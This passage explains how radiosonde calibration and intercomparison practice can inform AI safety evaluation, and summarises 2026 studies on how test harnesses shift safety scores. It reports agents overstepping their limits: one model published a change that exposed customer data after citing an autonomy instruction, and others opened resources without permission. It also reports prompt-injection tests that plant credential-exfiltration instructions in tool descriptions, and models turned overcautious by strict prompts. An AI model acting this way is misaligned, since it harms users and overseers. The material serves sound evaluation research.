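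The correction also magnifies errors. If the second reading is one point too high, the corrected value rises to about 14.5%. If the software assumes a time constant of 60 seconds, the corrected value is 15%. With readings one second apart, the formula multiplies an error in the second reading by about 80, so the software has to smooth the data, which blurs some of the detail again.

GRUAN's version of the lag correction calculates τ, the humidity sensor's response time, from the air temperature. Its formula gives about 8 seconds at −40 °C and 85 seconds at −70 °C, close to WMO's values, although Dirksen and colleagues elsewhere give about 20 seconds at −40 °C. They set τ 20% below the laboratory average so that the software slightly undercorrects about 95% of sensors rather than adding false detail. The temperature sensor responds within two seconds even at 3 hPa, and GRUAN does not correct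 its lag.

How well the method works depends on the conditions. *In Situ Validation of a Correction for Time-Lag and Bias Errors* (Miloshevich, Vömel and colleagues, 2003) compared RS80 readings from 40 flights with those from a frost-point hygrometer on the same balloon, and found that the correction restored layers the slow sensor had smoothed away. In the 2010 WMO campaign at Yangjiang in southern China, where the upper air was very cold, corrected profiles looked reasonable in only about 65% of cases and quite wrong in the rest. WMO concluded that near the tropical tropopause a sensor needs a time constant of three minutes or less. Otherwise, the correction may mainly amplify noise and the effects of leftover water.

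### Water and ice after cloud

A thermometer that gets wet in a cloud reads too low after leaving it, because evaporating water cools the thermometer until it dries. Water that freezes on the thermometer releases heat, which pushes the reading towards 0 °C. If an ice-covered thermometer enters air above 0 °C, it stays at 0 °C until the ice melts.

Water that stays on the instrument also distorts humidity readings higher up. In a WMO example, a sensor reads 5 percentage points too moist at −60 °C. If the extra moisture remains, the error grows to 40 points at −75 °C, because saturated air there holds only about an eighth as much vapour.

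Manufacturers deal with this mainly through design. The RS92 has a water-repellent coating on its temperature sensor and heats its two humidity sensors alternately until the air reaches −60 °C or 100 hPa. For the RS41, Vaisala put a heater and a small thermometer on the humidity chip. The thermometer also lets the software use the chip's measured temperature instead of estimating how much the sun has warmed it.

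GRUAN's RS92 software does not correct for evaporative cooling, because the error depends on how much water the sensor picked up, which is unknown. Software can still look for signs of the error just above a cloud, where the measured temperature falls faster with height than it would in stable air and the humidity drops sharply. Dirksen and colleagues planned to detect such points and increase the uncertainty stated for them.

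### Contamination and drift before launch

Some RS80s read too dry even before launch because molecules from the packaging had settled in the polymer film and taken up places that water molecules would have occupied. Vaisala tested stored radiosondes of five different ages, and other researchers fitted a curve to the results and used it to calculate a correction for any age and humidity.

Miloshevich and colleagues tested that curve in their 40 RS80 flights. Before correction, the radiosondes read 6.4 points too dry on average, whatever their age. After correction, the young ones still read too dry and many old ones read too moist. The curve had a false peak at five years because it was based on few radiosondes younger than six months or older than 2.75 years. For one 6.7-year-old radiosonde, it gave a correction with the wrong sign. The errors shrank when the researchers treated every radiosonde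 as one year old, which fits the idea that contamination builds up quickly and then stops.

Vaisala addressed the cause in 2000 by sealing the sensor under a cap until launch. In Wang and Zhang's GPS comparison, the dry bias of the older version, the RS80A, fell from 6.1% in 2000 to 3.9% in 2001. The newer RS80H went from 2.6% too dry to 1.1% too moist.

Staff are supposed to heat an RS92's humidity sensors before launch to drive off contaminants. Some GRUAN stations then place the radiosonde in a vessel of saturated air above distilled water, where it should read 100%. Dirksen and colleagues report that this check revealed that staff at one station had routinely skipped the heating, so its sensors read 1 to 5 percentage points too dry. At the Lindenberg observatory in Germany, the same check showed that the RS92's readings in saturated air shifted by almost 4 percentage points between 2006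 and 2013.

### Errors that software adds

Vaisala's pre-launch check of the RS92 introduced a bias in the humidity readings. The operator placed the sensors over a drying agent, and the software treated the air there as completely dry and subtracted whatever humidity the sensors read from the entire profile. An aging drying agent leaves some moisture in the air, so the software was subtracting a correct reading as if it were an error. At Lindenberg this reading was usually below 0.1 percentage points with a fresh drying agent and rose to as much as 1 point as the agent aged. GRUAN can reverse the subtraction only because Vaisala's data file stores the amount.

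Rounding causes another avoidable error. Vaisala's standard files gave humidity in whole percentage points, and Miloshevich and colleagues note that this adds more than 10% uncertainty to readings below 5%. Rounding also removes small changes that the time-lag correction needs.

A software update can change a temperature record without any change to the radiosonde. In 2010 Vaisala raised the RS92's maximum solar correction at 5 hPa from 0.63 to 0.78 K. Climate researchers want instruments to stay stable to within 0.1 K over the long term, so the update alone exceeded their limit at that height. Humidity readings depend even more on the software. When Dirksen and colleagues processed the same 2012 daytime flights with GRUAN's and Vaisala's software, GRUAN's profiles were up to 15% moister, partly because that version of Vaisala's software did not yet correct for solar heating of the humidity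 sensor.

### Errors with a known mechanism

These errors are manageable because most of them come from known physical mechanisms that a laboratory can reproduce. ISO's new tests are based on the same principle. A chamber experiment shows how the error depends on sunlight, pressure and airflow, and that relationship applies to flights at other stations, even where nobody flew a second instrument. An in-flight comparison measures the error only under the conditions of those flights. WMO warns that cloud and ground reflection often vary little during one campaign, so the measured bias can look more certain than it is, and a campaign elsewhere may find a different bias.

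To correct an AI harness in this way, evaluators would need a similar rule, such as one for predicting how much a longer time limit would change the unsafe rate of a model they have tested with only one limit.

A rule derived from an experiment can still fail outside the conditions tested. GRUAN's chambers work at room temperature, but von Rohden and colleagues cite Korean measurements showing that sunlight heats a sensor more when the thin air around it is also cold.

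Corrections are even less certain when nobody knows the mechanism behind an error. The RS92 also read several percent too dry around −50 °C at night, which neither sunlight nor time lag explains. Dirksen and colleagues attribute this to the factory calibration and multiply readings at that temperature by 1.06. They give the factor an uncertainty of 0.06, as large as the correction itself.

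## How a test harness changes a safety score

If two radiosondes on one balloon give different readings, at least one is wrong, but two test harnesses can give the same model different scores and both be right. A harness may misreport what the model did, for example by recording an answer of A as B. It may also change what the model does, for example when its instructions lead an agent to finish a task that it would otherwise have refused. Only misreporting is an instrument error, although people call both effects bias. An agent that causes more harm in one harness is less safe there, and adjusting its score to remove the difference would hide that risk from people who use the harness.

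Evaluators can partly separate the two effects by storing the outputs and scoring them twice. Let *R*<sub>XY</sub> be the unsafe rate when harness X produces the outputs and the parser and judge of harness Y score them. The gap between harnesses A and B is then

$$R_{BB} - R_{AA} = \underbrace{(R_{BB} - R_{AB})}_{\text{different outputs}} + \underbrace{(R_{AB} - R_{AA})}_{\text{different scoring}}$$

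Suppose harness A reports that 4% of a model's outputs are unsafe and harness B reports 7%. If B's judge rescores A's stored outputs and labels 6% unsafe, the difference in scoring accounts for two of the three percentage points, and the difference in outputs accounts for the other one. The split may differ if A's judge rescores B's outputs instead, because a judge can be stricter with one style of answer than with another. Rescoring also cannot recover text that a harness lost before storing the output.

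### Six models in four configurations

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested the February 2026 versions of six models on 2,617 items from four benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and a set of sycophancy questions for agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which mix harmful requests with harmless ones that a model may wrongly refuse. A language model judges the answers on this benchmark.

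The models answered the items in four configurations. In the direct configuration, the model gets the question in a single call. In ReAct, the model works in a loop of up to five rounds, where it reasons and can use a calculator, a text search or a scratchpad. In the multi-agent configuration, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers them separately and combines the results. Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112. Most of those removed were empty or came from the wrong model. The table gives the share of safe answers under direct prompting and the change, in percentage points, in each of the other three configurations.

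| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy items) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| All models | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

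Before collecting data, Gringras set 2 points as the largest change that would count as practically no effect. ReAct and multi-agent both stayed within that margin on average. The 95% confidence interval for the map-reduce loss runs from 6.4 to 8.1 points. Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the test software and was also one of the models tested, but the loss is still 5.6 points when its results are excluded.

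The pooled loss depends on the mix of benchmarks and models. Map-reduce lowered the TruthfulQA score by 19.3 points and raised the XSTest and OR-Bench score by 8.4, so a test with more refusal items would have shown a smaller loss. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Because the harness and the model interact, subtracting one harness offset from both models' scores would leave both wrong.

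### Question format

Gringras also compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same 220 items, using 4,400 answers from five of the models. To test whether the format also matters outside safety, the comparison included items from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from a set of factual questions about AI.

| Items | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
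| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the safety items, models scored about 5 to 20 points higher without the answer options. The format also changed which model scored highest on resisting sycophancy. GPT-5.2 led in multiple-choice form, with 57.1% against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude led in open-ended form, with 75.0% against 60.0%.

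Part of the difference could be scoring error, because the scoring method changed along with the format. Software matched the multiple-choice answers to a key, while a language model judged the open-ended ones and may have been lenient. A second language model found none of the BBQ verdicts it checked too lenient, but it checked only 30. The factual questions about AI were meant as a further check, and their difference is close to zero, but with only ten items the interval runs from −16 to +15 points. Having one judge score both versions would be a better test.

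### Prompts

To isolate the effect of wording, Gringras ran 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA items through four-call chains that differed only in their instructions. With minimal instructions, every model's BBQ accuracy stayed within 4 points of its score under direct prompting. With instructions to check aggressively for bias, accuracy fell in all six models, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. The models had become too cautious, and when the passage contained the answer, they responded "cannot be determined" 31.6% of the time, up from 9.4%. Instructions to check aggressively for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by up to 18.7 points.

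The models gave different answers here, so these are not scoring errors. If a developer's harness includes such a check, the reported score would be accurate for that configuration but would not apply to the model without the check.

A benchmark's prompt can also interfere with a scaffold. In all ten trial cases with GPT-5.2, a restrictive benchmark prompt stopped another scaffold, the Recursive Language Model, from working as designed. A record that listed only the scaffold's name would therefore have misdescribed the configuration tested.

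### How map-reduce lost the answer options

The map-reduce loss can be traced to how the scaffold splits the question. It first asks the model to break the question into parts, using a general prompt that does not mention multiple choice, and the model usually writes sub-questions without the answer options. A separate call then answers each sub-question and receives only that sub-question. A final call receives the original question, its options and the partial answers, and has to choose an option using partial answers that were usually written without the options.

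Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs to confirm this. The original question contained answer options in 75 of the runs, but options appeared in none of the 150 first sub-questions, 3 of the 148 second ones and 5 of the 125 third ones.

A rerun on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items with five models then put the options back into every sub-question, with a note to consider them.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
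|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options therefore seem to explain most of the loss for Claude and none of it for Llama. The added note may also have helped, so the percentages may not measure the effect of the options alone.

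Whether this loss is an error depends on the measurand. The score is correct for the model and scaffold together, because anyone who puts multiple-choice questions through this scaffold will get the worse answers, but it is wrong for the model alone. It is probably a poor guide to how map-reduce affects ordinary use, because few users supply a list of possible answers with their question.

"Map-reduce" can refer to different versions of a harness, so the name alone doesn't identify which one ran. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, has a map-reduce chain in which every call also includes the original question. On the same 50 BBQ items with DeepSeek, the score fell 4 points with LangChain's chain and 28 points with Gringras's version.

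### Agents in different harnesses

Four other studies from 2026 test agents that edit files, run programs or send messages. Their findings differ on how much the harness matters, partly because the studies check for harm in different places.

*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in five coding harnesses, with 51 combinations and 86,496 runs. Each of the 212 tasks contains a risk. In one, a tool's description includes an instruction to attach the machine's settings, including secret credentials, to a routine query. After the run, a program checks the service's records to see whether the credentials arrived, so the verdict does not depend on what the agent wrote or what the harness displayed. Each task has a harmless twin, and a task is scored only if the agent completes the twin in all four attempts, so an agent cannot look safe merely because it is incapable.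 A task counts as compromised if any of four runs causes harm.

GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of tasks in the simple harness Mini-SWE-agent and on 77.0% in OpenAI's Codex. It passed 96.2% of the twins in both, which is strong evidence that the model really behaved differently. The eight other models that ran in both harnesses averaged about 63% in Mini-SWE-agent and 64% in Codex. An offset for Codex based on those eight would be about one point and would miss nearly all of GLM-5.3's 49-point change.

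One possible reason is that Codex includes an instruction to keep going until the request is completely resolved, and Mini-SWE-agent does not. In one Codex run, the model Kimi-K3 recognised that a change would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then cited the harness's instruction to work autonomously, made the change and published it. In another run with the same instruction, it stopped. Kimi-K3's overall rate was only 4 points higher in Codex than in Mini-SWE-agent, so the instruction cannot have the same effect on every model.

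*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan et al., 2026) hid malicious instructions in 128 otherwise harmless tasks and tested 14 combinations of six models and three harnesses, three times each. For GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded in 54.7% of runs in the harness OpenClaw and 12.6% in Nanobot, although the model completed over 90% of the tasks in both. The ranking of models also changed, with GLM-5.2 safest in Nanobot and MiniMax M3 safest in OpenClaw and the third harness, Hermes.

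In this study, GPT-5.4 judged each run from its log and the resulting changes to files and simulated services. It agreed with fixed checks of the outcome on 89.7% of a sample of 360 runs. An error rate of about 10% could not produce a 42-point gap unless the errors fell mostly on one combination. The attack result therefore probably reflects a real difference in behaviour, though it is less certain than a result based entirely on fixed checks.

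The study's measure of whether a model noticed the attack is harder to interpret, because it counts only warnings that appear in the record. The four models that ran in every harness identified a risk in an average of 48% of runs in Hermes and 77% in OpenClaw. But attacks succeeded less often in Hermes, at 42% compared with 55% in OpenClaw. The models may have avoided attacks in Hermes without comment, or Hermes may have recorded less of what they wrote, and the judge's labels don't show which explanation is right.

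*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), which covers newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, found a much smaller harness effect. The study ran 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as arranging appointments and checking bills. It used three levels of reasoning effort and three attempts at each, for a total of 53,100 runs. Differences between models accounted for 75.5% of the variation in safety failures, and differences between harnesses for 4.7%. The failure rate was highest in Claude Code, at 17.5%, and lowest in Codex, at 14.5%.

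Even that 3-point gap comes mostly from runs that left no files. For most tasks the judge examines the files the agent leaves behind, so a run that leaves none fails its safety criteria along with all the others. Muse Wonder Full, a model from Meta, left no files in 18.9% of its Claude Code runs. Excluding such runs reduces the gap between the two harnesses to 0.5 points. Koc and colleagues treated every run that failed all its criteria as one that left no files, so they may also have excluded a few unsafe runs that did leave files.

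ShellBench's safety criteria also cannot cleanly separate unsafe behaviour from an incomplete answer. Among the tasks chosen for public release, the most-failed safety criterion requires a plan for collecting a child from school, so an answer that does not mention the child fails. Koc and colleagues found the same problem in six of the ten most-failed criteria in that group. ShellBench's tasks mostly involve ordinary mistakes, whereas the other studies set traps, which may be another reason why the harness mattered less.

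An agent can also break a rule while producing a result that looks harmless. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit to detect this. It records every tool call, every resource the agents open and every message between them, through channels that the agents cannot see or alter. The team tested ten configurations, including three multi-agent frameworks, on 210 tasks. Most violations involved opening resources without permission or passing information to the wrong agent, and violations accumulated as runs grew longer. A harness that kept only final answers would miss these violations and make the same agents look safer.

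The logs can separate what an agent did from what it reported, but HarnessAudit's overall score mixes safety with competence. It multiplies the rate of following the rules by a weighted average in which task completion counts for 70% and two other measures count for 15% each. If those two measures are both 0.8, an agent that follows the rules 95% of the time and completes 50% of its work scores 0.56, while an agent that follows them 80% of the time and completes 90% scores 0.70. A joint run that compared only the overall scores would rank the less safe agent higher.

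### Token limits and answer parsing

A model that reaches its output limit may stop before it gives an answer. Gringras planned to allow scaffolded runs 2,048 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), but a configuration error left the limit at 1,024. When Gemini 3 Pro answered multiple-choice questions through the intermediary OpenRouter, where that limit applied, the software could not find a choice in 3.0% of cases, compared with 0.6% through Google's own two services.

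How an evaluator handles unreadable answers can reverse a result. ReAct lowered Gemini's score on the multiple-choice items by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when they were excluded. For Claude Opus 4.6 under map-reduce, excluding them reduced the loss from 14.7 to 10.7 points.

Scoring software can misread even a complete answer. Llama 4 often discusses several options before choosing one. When the software took the last option mentioned instead of the first, the model's BBQ accuracy rose from 76.7% to 93.0%. In a side comparison of agent frameworks, the software searched for a single capital letter and mistook the word "I" for an answer. Two frameworks, one that tended to give long answers and one that tended to give single letters, scored 48 points apart before the fix and 15 points apart after it.

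Another bug left the answer options out of the BBQ questions in the same comparison. No model chose "unknown", which made the frameworks look strongly biased. Gringras found both bugs by reading the raw prompts and answers. Varying the statistical analysis had not exposed the misread letter, because every version used the same faulty scores. Rescoring the stored outputs fixes a parser error, but fixing missing options requires running the models again.

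### Computing environment

There is less evidence on computing environments. Neither Gringras nor Feng and colleagues changed the host or hardware while keeping everything else fixed. But they did find that the same model can unintentionally be run under quite different conditions.

Feng and colleagues logged the requests that each harness sent. Mini-SWE-agent set GLM-5.3's temperature to zero, whereas Codex didn't set a temperature, so the host's default applied. The model's 49-point change is therefore an effect of the whole harness, and not necessarily of Codex's instructions. Among the other harnesses, OpenCode and Pi limited each response to 8,192 tokens, while Claude Code allowed at least 32,000. Codex also set the reasoning effort to medium for GPT-5.5 but to low for GPT-5.6-Sol, so any comparison of the two models in Codex also compares two levels of effort. In an extra test, turning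 on reasoning for Claude Opus 4.8 lowered the share of harmful runs from 27% to 23%, but the temperature changed at the same time.

Some models also return a record of their reasoning that the harness must send back with the next request. The tested version of Codex drops a signature that Claude needs to resume its reasoning, and Claude Code drops the encrypted reasoning of GPT models. Feng and colleagues left out these pairings because the models would have lost their reasoning at every step.

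Sometimes a test is answered by a different model from the one being evaluated. All 2,000 sycophancy answers that Gringras had collected for Gemini 3 Pro actually came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, much as a weather station might report the wrong radiosonde code. Koc and colleagues avoided a similar risk by not running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Hermes, because Hermes could not restrict requests to DeepSeek's own servers.

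### Disagreement between judges

An earlier version of Gringras's study used keywords to detect refusals in the XSTest and OR-Bench answers. Rescoring them with a language model changed four of five exploratory findings. The keyword classifier had shown DeepSeek becoming 14.2 points weaker on borderline requests, while the language model showed it becoming 3.6 points stronger. The measured share of intermediate calls that leaked information fell from 39.3% to 4.4% on rescoring. The keyword classifier tended to misclassify an agent's lengthy reasoning as partial compliance. Both methods showed that map-reduce makes models refuse fewer harmless requests, by 15.3 points with keywords and 13.7 with the language model.

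Language models used as judges also disagree with one another. Gemini 3 Flash, the main judge, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same label in 94.7% of 3,451 comparisons on these refusal items. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.86. When GPT-5.2 rescored 50 answers from the same benchmark, its kappa with the original labels was only 0.49. That sample was small and weighted towards long answers, which may be harder to judge. On BBQ and TruthfulQA, where the original labels came from an answer key, GPT-5.2's kappa was above 0.9.

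A model judge's agreement with people can differ between passes and failures. Koc and colleagues had people grade a sample of decisions by the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, without seeing its verdicts. On safety criteria, the graders confirmed 81 of the judge's 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 failures. In a separate check, the judge repeatedly graded 40 unchanged submissions and gave six of them both a pass and a fail.

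## Choosing a reference when the true value is unknown

The choice of reference limits what a comparison can show. Under the intercomparison rules that WMO (2004) circulated, the host country should include at least one reference instrument with a calibration traceable to a national or international standard. If none exists, the organisers have to agree on a substitute, which they have always needed for radiosondes. In planning what became the 2022 campaign, a WMO task team wrote that earlier campaigns had no reference because "there is no World reference radiosonde". Although a laboratory can check a thermometer on the ground, no thermometer is known to be accurate at 30 km in full sunlight.

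Height was an exception because organisers of the 1985 campaign in the United States tracked the balloons with a high-precision radar, which showed the radiosondes' true height errors. *Global Criteria for Tracing the Improvements of Radiosondes over the Last Decades* (Jeannet, Bower and Calpini) reports that the height biases near 31 km in the first three campaigns spanned 1,000 to 2,000 metres.

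### Link radiosondes

All six campaigns between 1984 and 2005 used *link radiosondes*, which fly with every group of participants so that organisers can compare types that never share a balloon. In the 2005 campaign in Mauritius, for example, one participant's transmitters took up too much of the radio band for all the types to fly together, so the organisers formed two groups. The French Modem and Japanese Meisei radiosondes flew in one, the German Graw and American Sippican in the other, and Vaisala's RS92 in both.

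If Graw reads 0.3 K above the RS92 in its flights and Modem reads 0.2 K below the RS92 in its own, then Graw reads 0.5 K above Modem. Any bias in the RS92 cancels, provided it is the same in both sets of flights. If the RS92 read 0.4 K too high in one set and 0.2 K too high in the other, the difference between Graw and Modem would be off by 0.2 K. To keep the bias similar, the organisers launched one group at 09:00 and the other at 14:00, when the sun was at a similar height.

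A link between campaigns is weaker because manufacturers keep changing their instruments. Nash, Smout and colleagues note in *WMO Intercomparison of High Quality Radiosonde Systems*, the final report on the Mauritius campaign, that manufacturers had modified nearly all the temperature systems since the previous campaign four years earlier.

The zero point set by a link radiosonde is also arbitrary. If every other type reads 0.5 K above the link, the link may be 0.5 K too low or the others 0.5 K too high. Jeannet and colleagues therefore put more weight on the spread of the biases than on their distance from zero. Nash and colleagues warn against assuming that the RS92 was always the most reliable instrument.

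### Special reference instruments

The Mauritius organisers also flew two instruments that were meant to be better than the participating radiosondes. One was Sippican's three-thermistor radiosonde, whose sensors have different coatings and so absorb and emit different amounts of radiation. The differences between their readings show how far radiation has shifted each one.

In a simplified case, sunlight heats a black sensor twice as much as a white one, and they read −47.6 °C and −48.8 °C. The 1.2 K difference equals the white sensor's heating, so the air is at −50.0 °C. But the method magnifies mistakes. If the white sensor's calibration is 0.3 K too high, the calculated air temperature is 0.6 K too high. If someone swaps the two connections, the result is 3.6 K too high.

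Nash and colleagues found that several three-thermistor radiosondes had sensors in the wrong positions, and some had a sensor that read 1 K higher than the others. Ice sometimes covered all three sensors and made them behave as if they were black. The team rejected about 30% of these radiosondes. Pathack, Nash and colleagues report in *Preliminary Results of WMO Intercomparison of high quality radiosonde systems* that in many of the remaining daytime flights, the team corrected individual sensors by comparing them with the other radiosondes. The reference therefore depended partly on the instruments being tested against it. Pathack and colleagues thought its absolute values might be off by up to 0.2 K, though it still showed accurately how temperature changed with height in the stratosphere.

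For humidity, Nash and colleagues flew Snow White, a chilled-mirror hygrometer. In very dry layers the film of water on the mirror disappeared, and the cooler then chilled the mirror to an unrealistically low temperature. In the daytime version the mirror sits in a duct, where moisture can collect. Once the temperature falls to somewhere between −50 and −60 °C, that version can read about 10 percentage points moister than the night-time one. They concluded that it was unwise to use Snow White alone, because its faults were easiest to spot when good ordinary radiosondes flew beside it.

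Both instruments had gone through trials in Britain the summer before. Nash and colleagues still thought the instruments' failures reflected a general problem with expensive equipment, which gets far less testing than radiosondes in daily use.

### Averages of the participants

Where no reference instrument exists, WMO's rules allow organisers to use the median or most common value from the instruments under test as the reference, after excluding unrepresentative readings. In Mauritius, Nash and colleagues changed the zero point for comparisons from the RS92 to the average of the radiosonde types that had no large error with an identifiable source. They called the results "arbitrary references".

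An average works well when only one make has a fault. Charpentier reports that the Modem radiosonde read about 1 K too cold at night above 25 km, compared with an average of the other makes, because white paint cooled the sensor by radiating heat. Including Modem in a six-member average would have made the reference about 0.17 K colder and Modem's bias look smaller, while a median would have moved less.

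An average of the instruments fails as a reference when they share a fault. In Mauritius, sunlight made the ordinary humidity sensors read too dry, so a daytime average would have hidden much of the error. Pathack and colleagues instead used a night-time average of the RS92, Sippican and Snow White. To extend this reference to daytime, they assumed that Snow White's readings changed little in sunlight at the heights concerned. On that assumption, Sippican read up to 4 percentage points lower by day than by night at high humidity, and Modem read 8 to 16 points lower. Early comparisons with GPS measurements of total water vapour gave similar day–night differences, which supports the assumption.

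### Merging two GRUAN products

For the 2022 campaign, WMO's planners chose GRUAN data products as the reference. These give a corrected value and an uncertainty at every height. *DVAS -Data Visualization and Analysis Software* (Martucci, Dirksen and colleagues, 2020) describes the plan to check at least two products, from different radiosondes on the same balloon, against each other at each height and merge them where they agreed. Vaisala reports that the campaign used two products.

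The check divides the difference between the two values by its uncertainty:

$$k = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2}}$$

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two values and *u*₁ and *u*₂ their standard uncertainties. The software's documentation, MeteoSwiss' *dvas.tools.gdps package* (MeteoSwiss is the English name of MeteoSchweiz), describes a statistical test of whether *k* could plausibly come from a normal distribution. At the default setting, and with one difference per height, the test amounts to rejecting any pair with *k* beyond ±3. By default the software then drops both values and leaves no reference at that height. Otherwise it takes a weighted mean. With the usual weights, which favour the product with the smaller uncertainty, the result is

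$$x_{\text{ref}} = \frac{x_1/u_1^2 + x_2/u_2^2}{1/u_1^2 + 1/u_2^2}, \qquad u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/u_1^2 + 1/u_2^2}}$$

Three invented pairs of readings, in °C, show what the rule does.

| Product A | Product B | Size of *k* | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50.0 ± 0.2 | −50.5 ± 0.3 | 1.4 | −50.15 ± 0.17 |
| −50.0 ± 0.2 | −51.0 ± 0.3 | 2.8 | −50.31 ± 0.17 |
| −50.0 ± 0.2 | −51.2 ± 0.3 | 3.3 | None |

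The middle row is a problem because the products differ by a full degree, yet the merged value has a smaller stated uncertainty than either, exactly as in the first row. The formula calculates the merged uncertainty from the two stated uncertainties alone, regardless of how far apart the readings are.

It also assumes that the two products' errors are independent. The software treats errors from different radiosonde models as uncorrelated, which is reasonable for factory calibration. This is less safe for sunlight corrections, because those for two models could both rely on the same wrong estimate of how much light the clouds reflect. The two products would then agree, and the merged uncertainty would be too small.

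### Two reference products that disagree

In *Comparison of GRUAN data products for Meisei iMS-100 and Vaisala RS92 radiosondes*, Hoshino, Sugidachi and colleagues (2022) tested how well two such products agree. They flew the two radiosondes together 99 times at Tateno, near Tokyo, between 2017 and 2020. After removing flights with problems such as iced humidity sensors or large uncertainties, they kept 59 pairs, 29 by day and 30 by night.

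At night the iMS-100 product read about 0.1 K cooler than the RS92 product in the stratosphere, and at least 80% of the data agreed within two combined standard uncertainties. By day it read about 0.5 K cooler, and between 100 and 70 hPa (roughly 16 to 18 km) more than half the data differed by more than two combined standard uncertainties. Hoshino and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the different corrections for solar heating. They had no third radiosonde on these flights to show which product was closer to the true temperature.

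If organisers gave these two products equal weight, the daytime reference would lie about 0.25 K from each, so it would be wrong by that much even if one of them were perfect.

The comparison also exposed a weakness in the consistency check, which a data product can pass more easily if its stated uncertainty is larger. The RS-11G, an earlier Meisei radiosonde, had differed from the RS92 by only about 0.4 K in the daytime, yet a smaller share of its readings counted as agreeing than of the iMS-100's. Hoshino and colleagues think the iMS-100 did better because its product allows for the direction the sensor faces, which increases the stated uncertainty.

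### Four references for safety scores

The organiser of a joint run of AI evaluations has no true value either, because nobody knows how often a production model gives unsafe answers. The organiser can use four substitutes, which check different parts of the harness.

| Reference | Prompts and scaffold | Judge | Errors that all laboratories share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of laboratories | Relative to the others | Relative to the others | No |
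| Expert-labelled transcripts | No | Yes | Yes, in judging |
| Common reference harness | Relative to that harness | Relative to that harness | No |
| Planted-behaviour models | Yes, for the planted behaviour | Yes, for the planted behaviour | Yes, for the planted behaviour |

The median of the laboratories' results is the easiest reference to obtain, since it needs no data beyond the joint run. If five laboratories test one model and report unsafe rates of 3%, 4%, 4%, 5% and 12%, the median is 4% and the organiser can check the 12% result first. But that result may be the only correct one. If the other four laboratories use judges built on the same language model, they may all miss the same kind of harmful answer, much as the humidity sensors all read too dry in sunlight.

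The median has another problem in AI evaluations that it does not have in radiosonde intercomparisons. Laboratories with different scaffolds may correctly measure different behaviour, and then the median describes no configuration that anyone uses. The organiser can avoid this by having every laboratory's judge score the same stored outputs and taking the median of those scores. A median of whole-harness scores is better used to find outliers than as a reference.

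### Transcripts labelled by experts

Expert labels provide a reference only for the judge. In a joint run, every laboratory's judge would label the same stored transcripts that the experts labelled. The organiser would count missed unsafe answers and false alarms separately, because the two errors shift the published rate in opposite directions.

The main requirement is expert time. If three experts spend five minutes each on 600 transcripts, that takes 150 hours, and a long agent transcript may need far more than five minutes. The choice of transcripts matters as much as their number. A random sample of 600 with an unsafe rate of 4% contains only 24 unsafe transcripts. If a judge catches about 90% of them, the standard uncertainty of that rate is 6 percentage points. With 300 unsafe transcripts, the uncertainty falls to under 2 points.

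An organiser looking for 300 unsafe transcripts has to send the experts a random sample of unflagged transcripts as well as those that existing judges have flagged, even though most of the unflagged ones will be harmless. Using only flagged transcripts leaves out the unsafe answers that every judge missed, which makes all the judges look better than they are.

Experts also make mistakes and disagree. If they differ on 10% of the transcripts, their labels can hardly show whether a judge with a 3% error rate is better than one with a 5% error rate. Some harms are hard to recognise from text because, for example, a reader can't easily tell whether a set of chemical instructions would work. For agents, a program can sometimes replace the expert, as in *V³AST-Bench*.

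### A common reference harness

A common harness would serve as the link radiosonde. Every laboratory would run it beside its own harness, on the same models and items, and report the difference in scores. This comparison covers every step from prompt to score. The common harness also provides a check that the other references lack. If its scores for one model differ between two laboratories by more than chance allows, something outside the harness must differ, such as the host, the model version or the way staff ran the test.

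Each laboratory has to do a second set of runs, and somebody has to maintain the common software. The problem with the Mauritius instruments could recur here, because a harness built for occasional joint runs will get less use than the laboratories' own harnesses and may contain more undiscovered bugs.

The more serious difficulty is that a link works only if its own error stays constant, but a harness effect can depend heavily on the model, as it did for GLM-5.3 in Codex. The organiser would therefore have to report the difference for each model separately.

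### Planted-behaviour models

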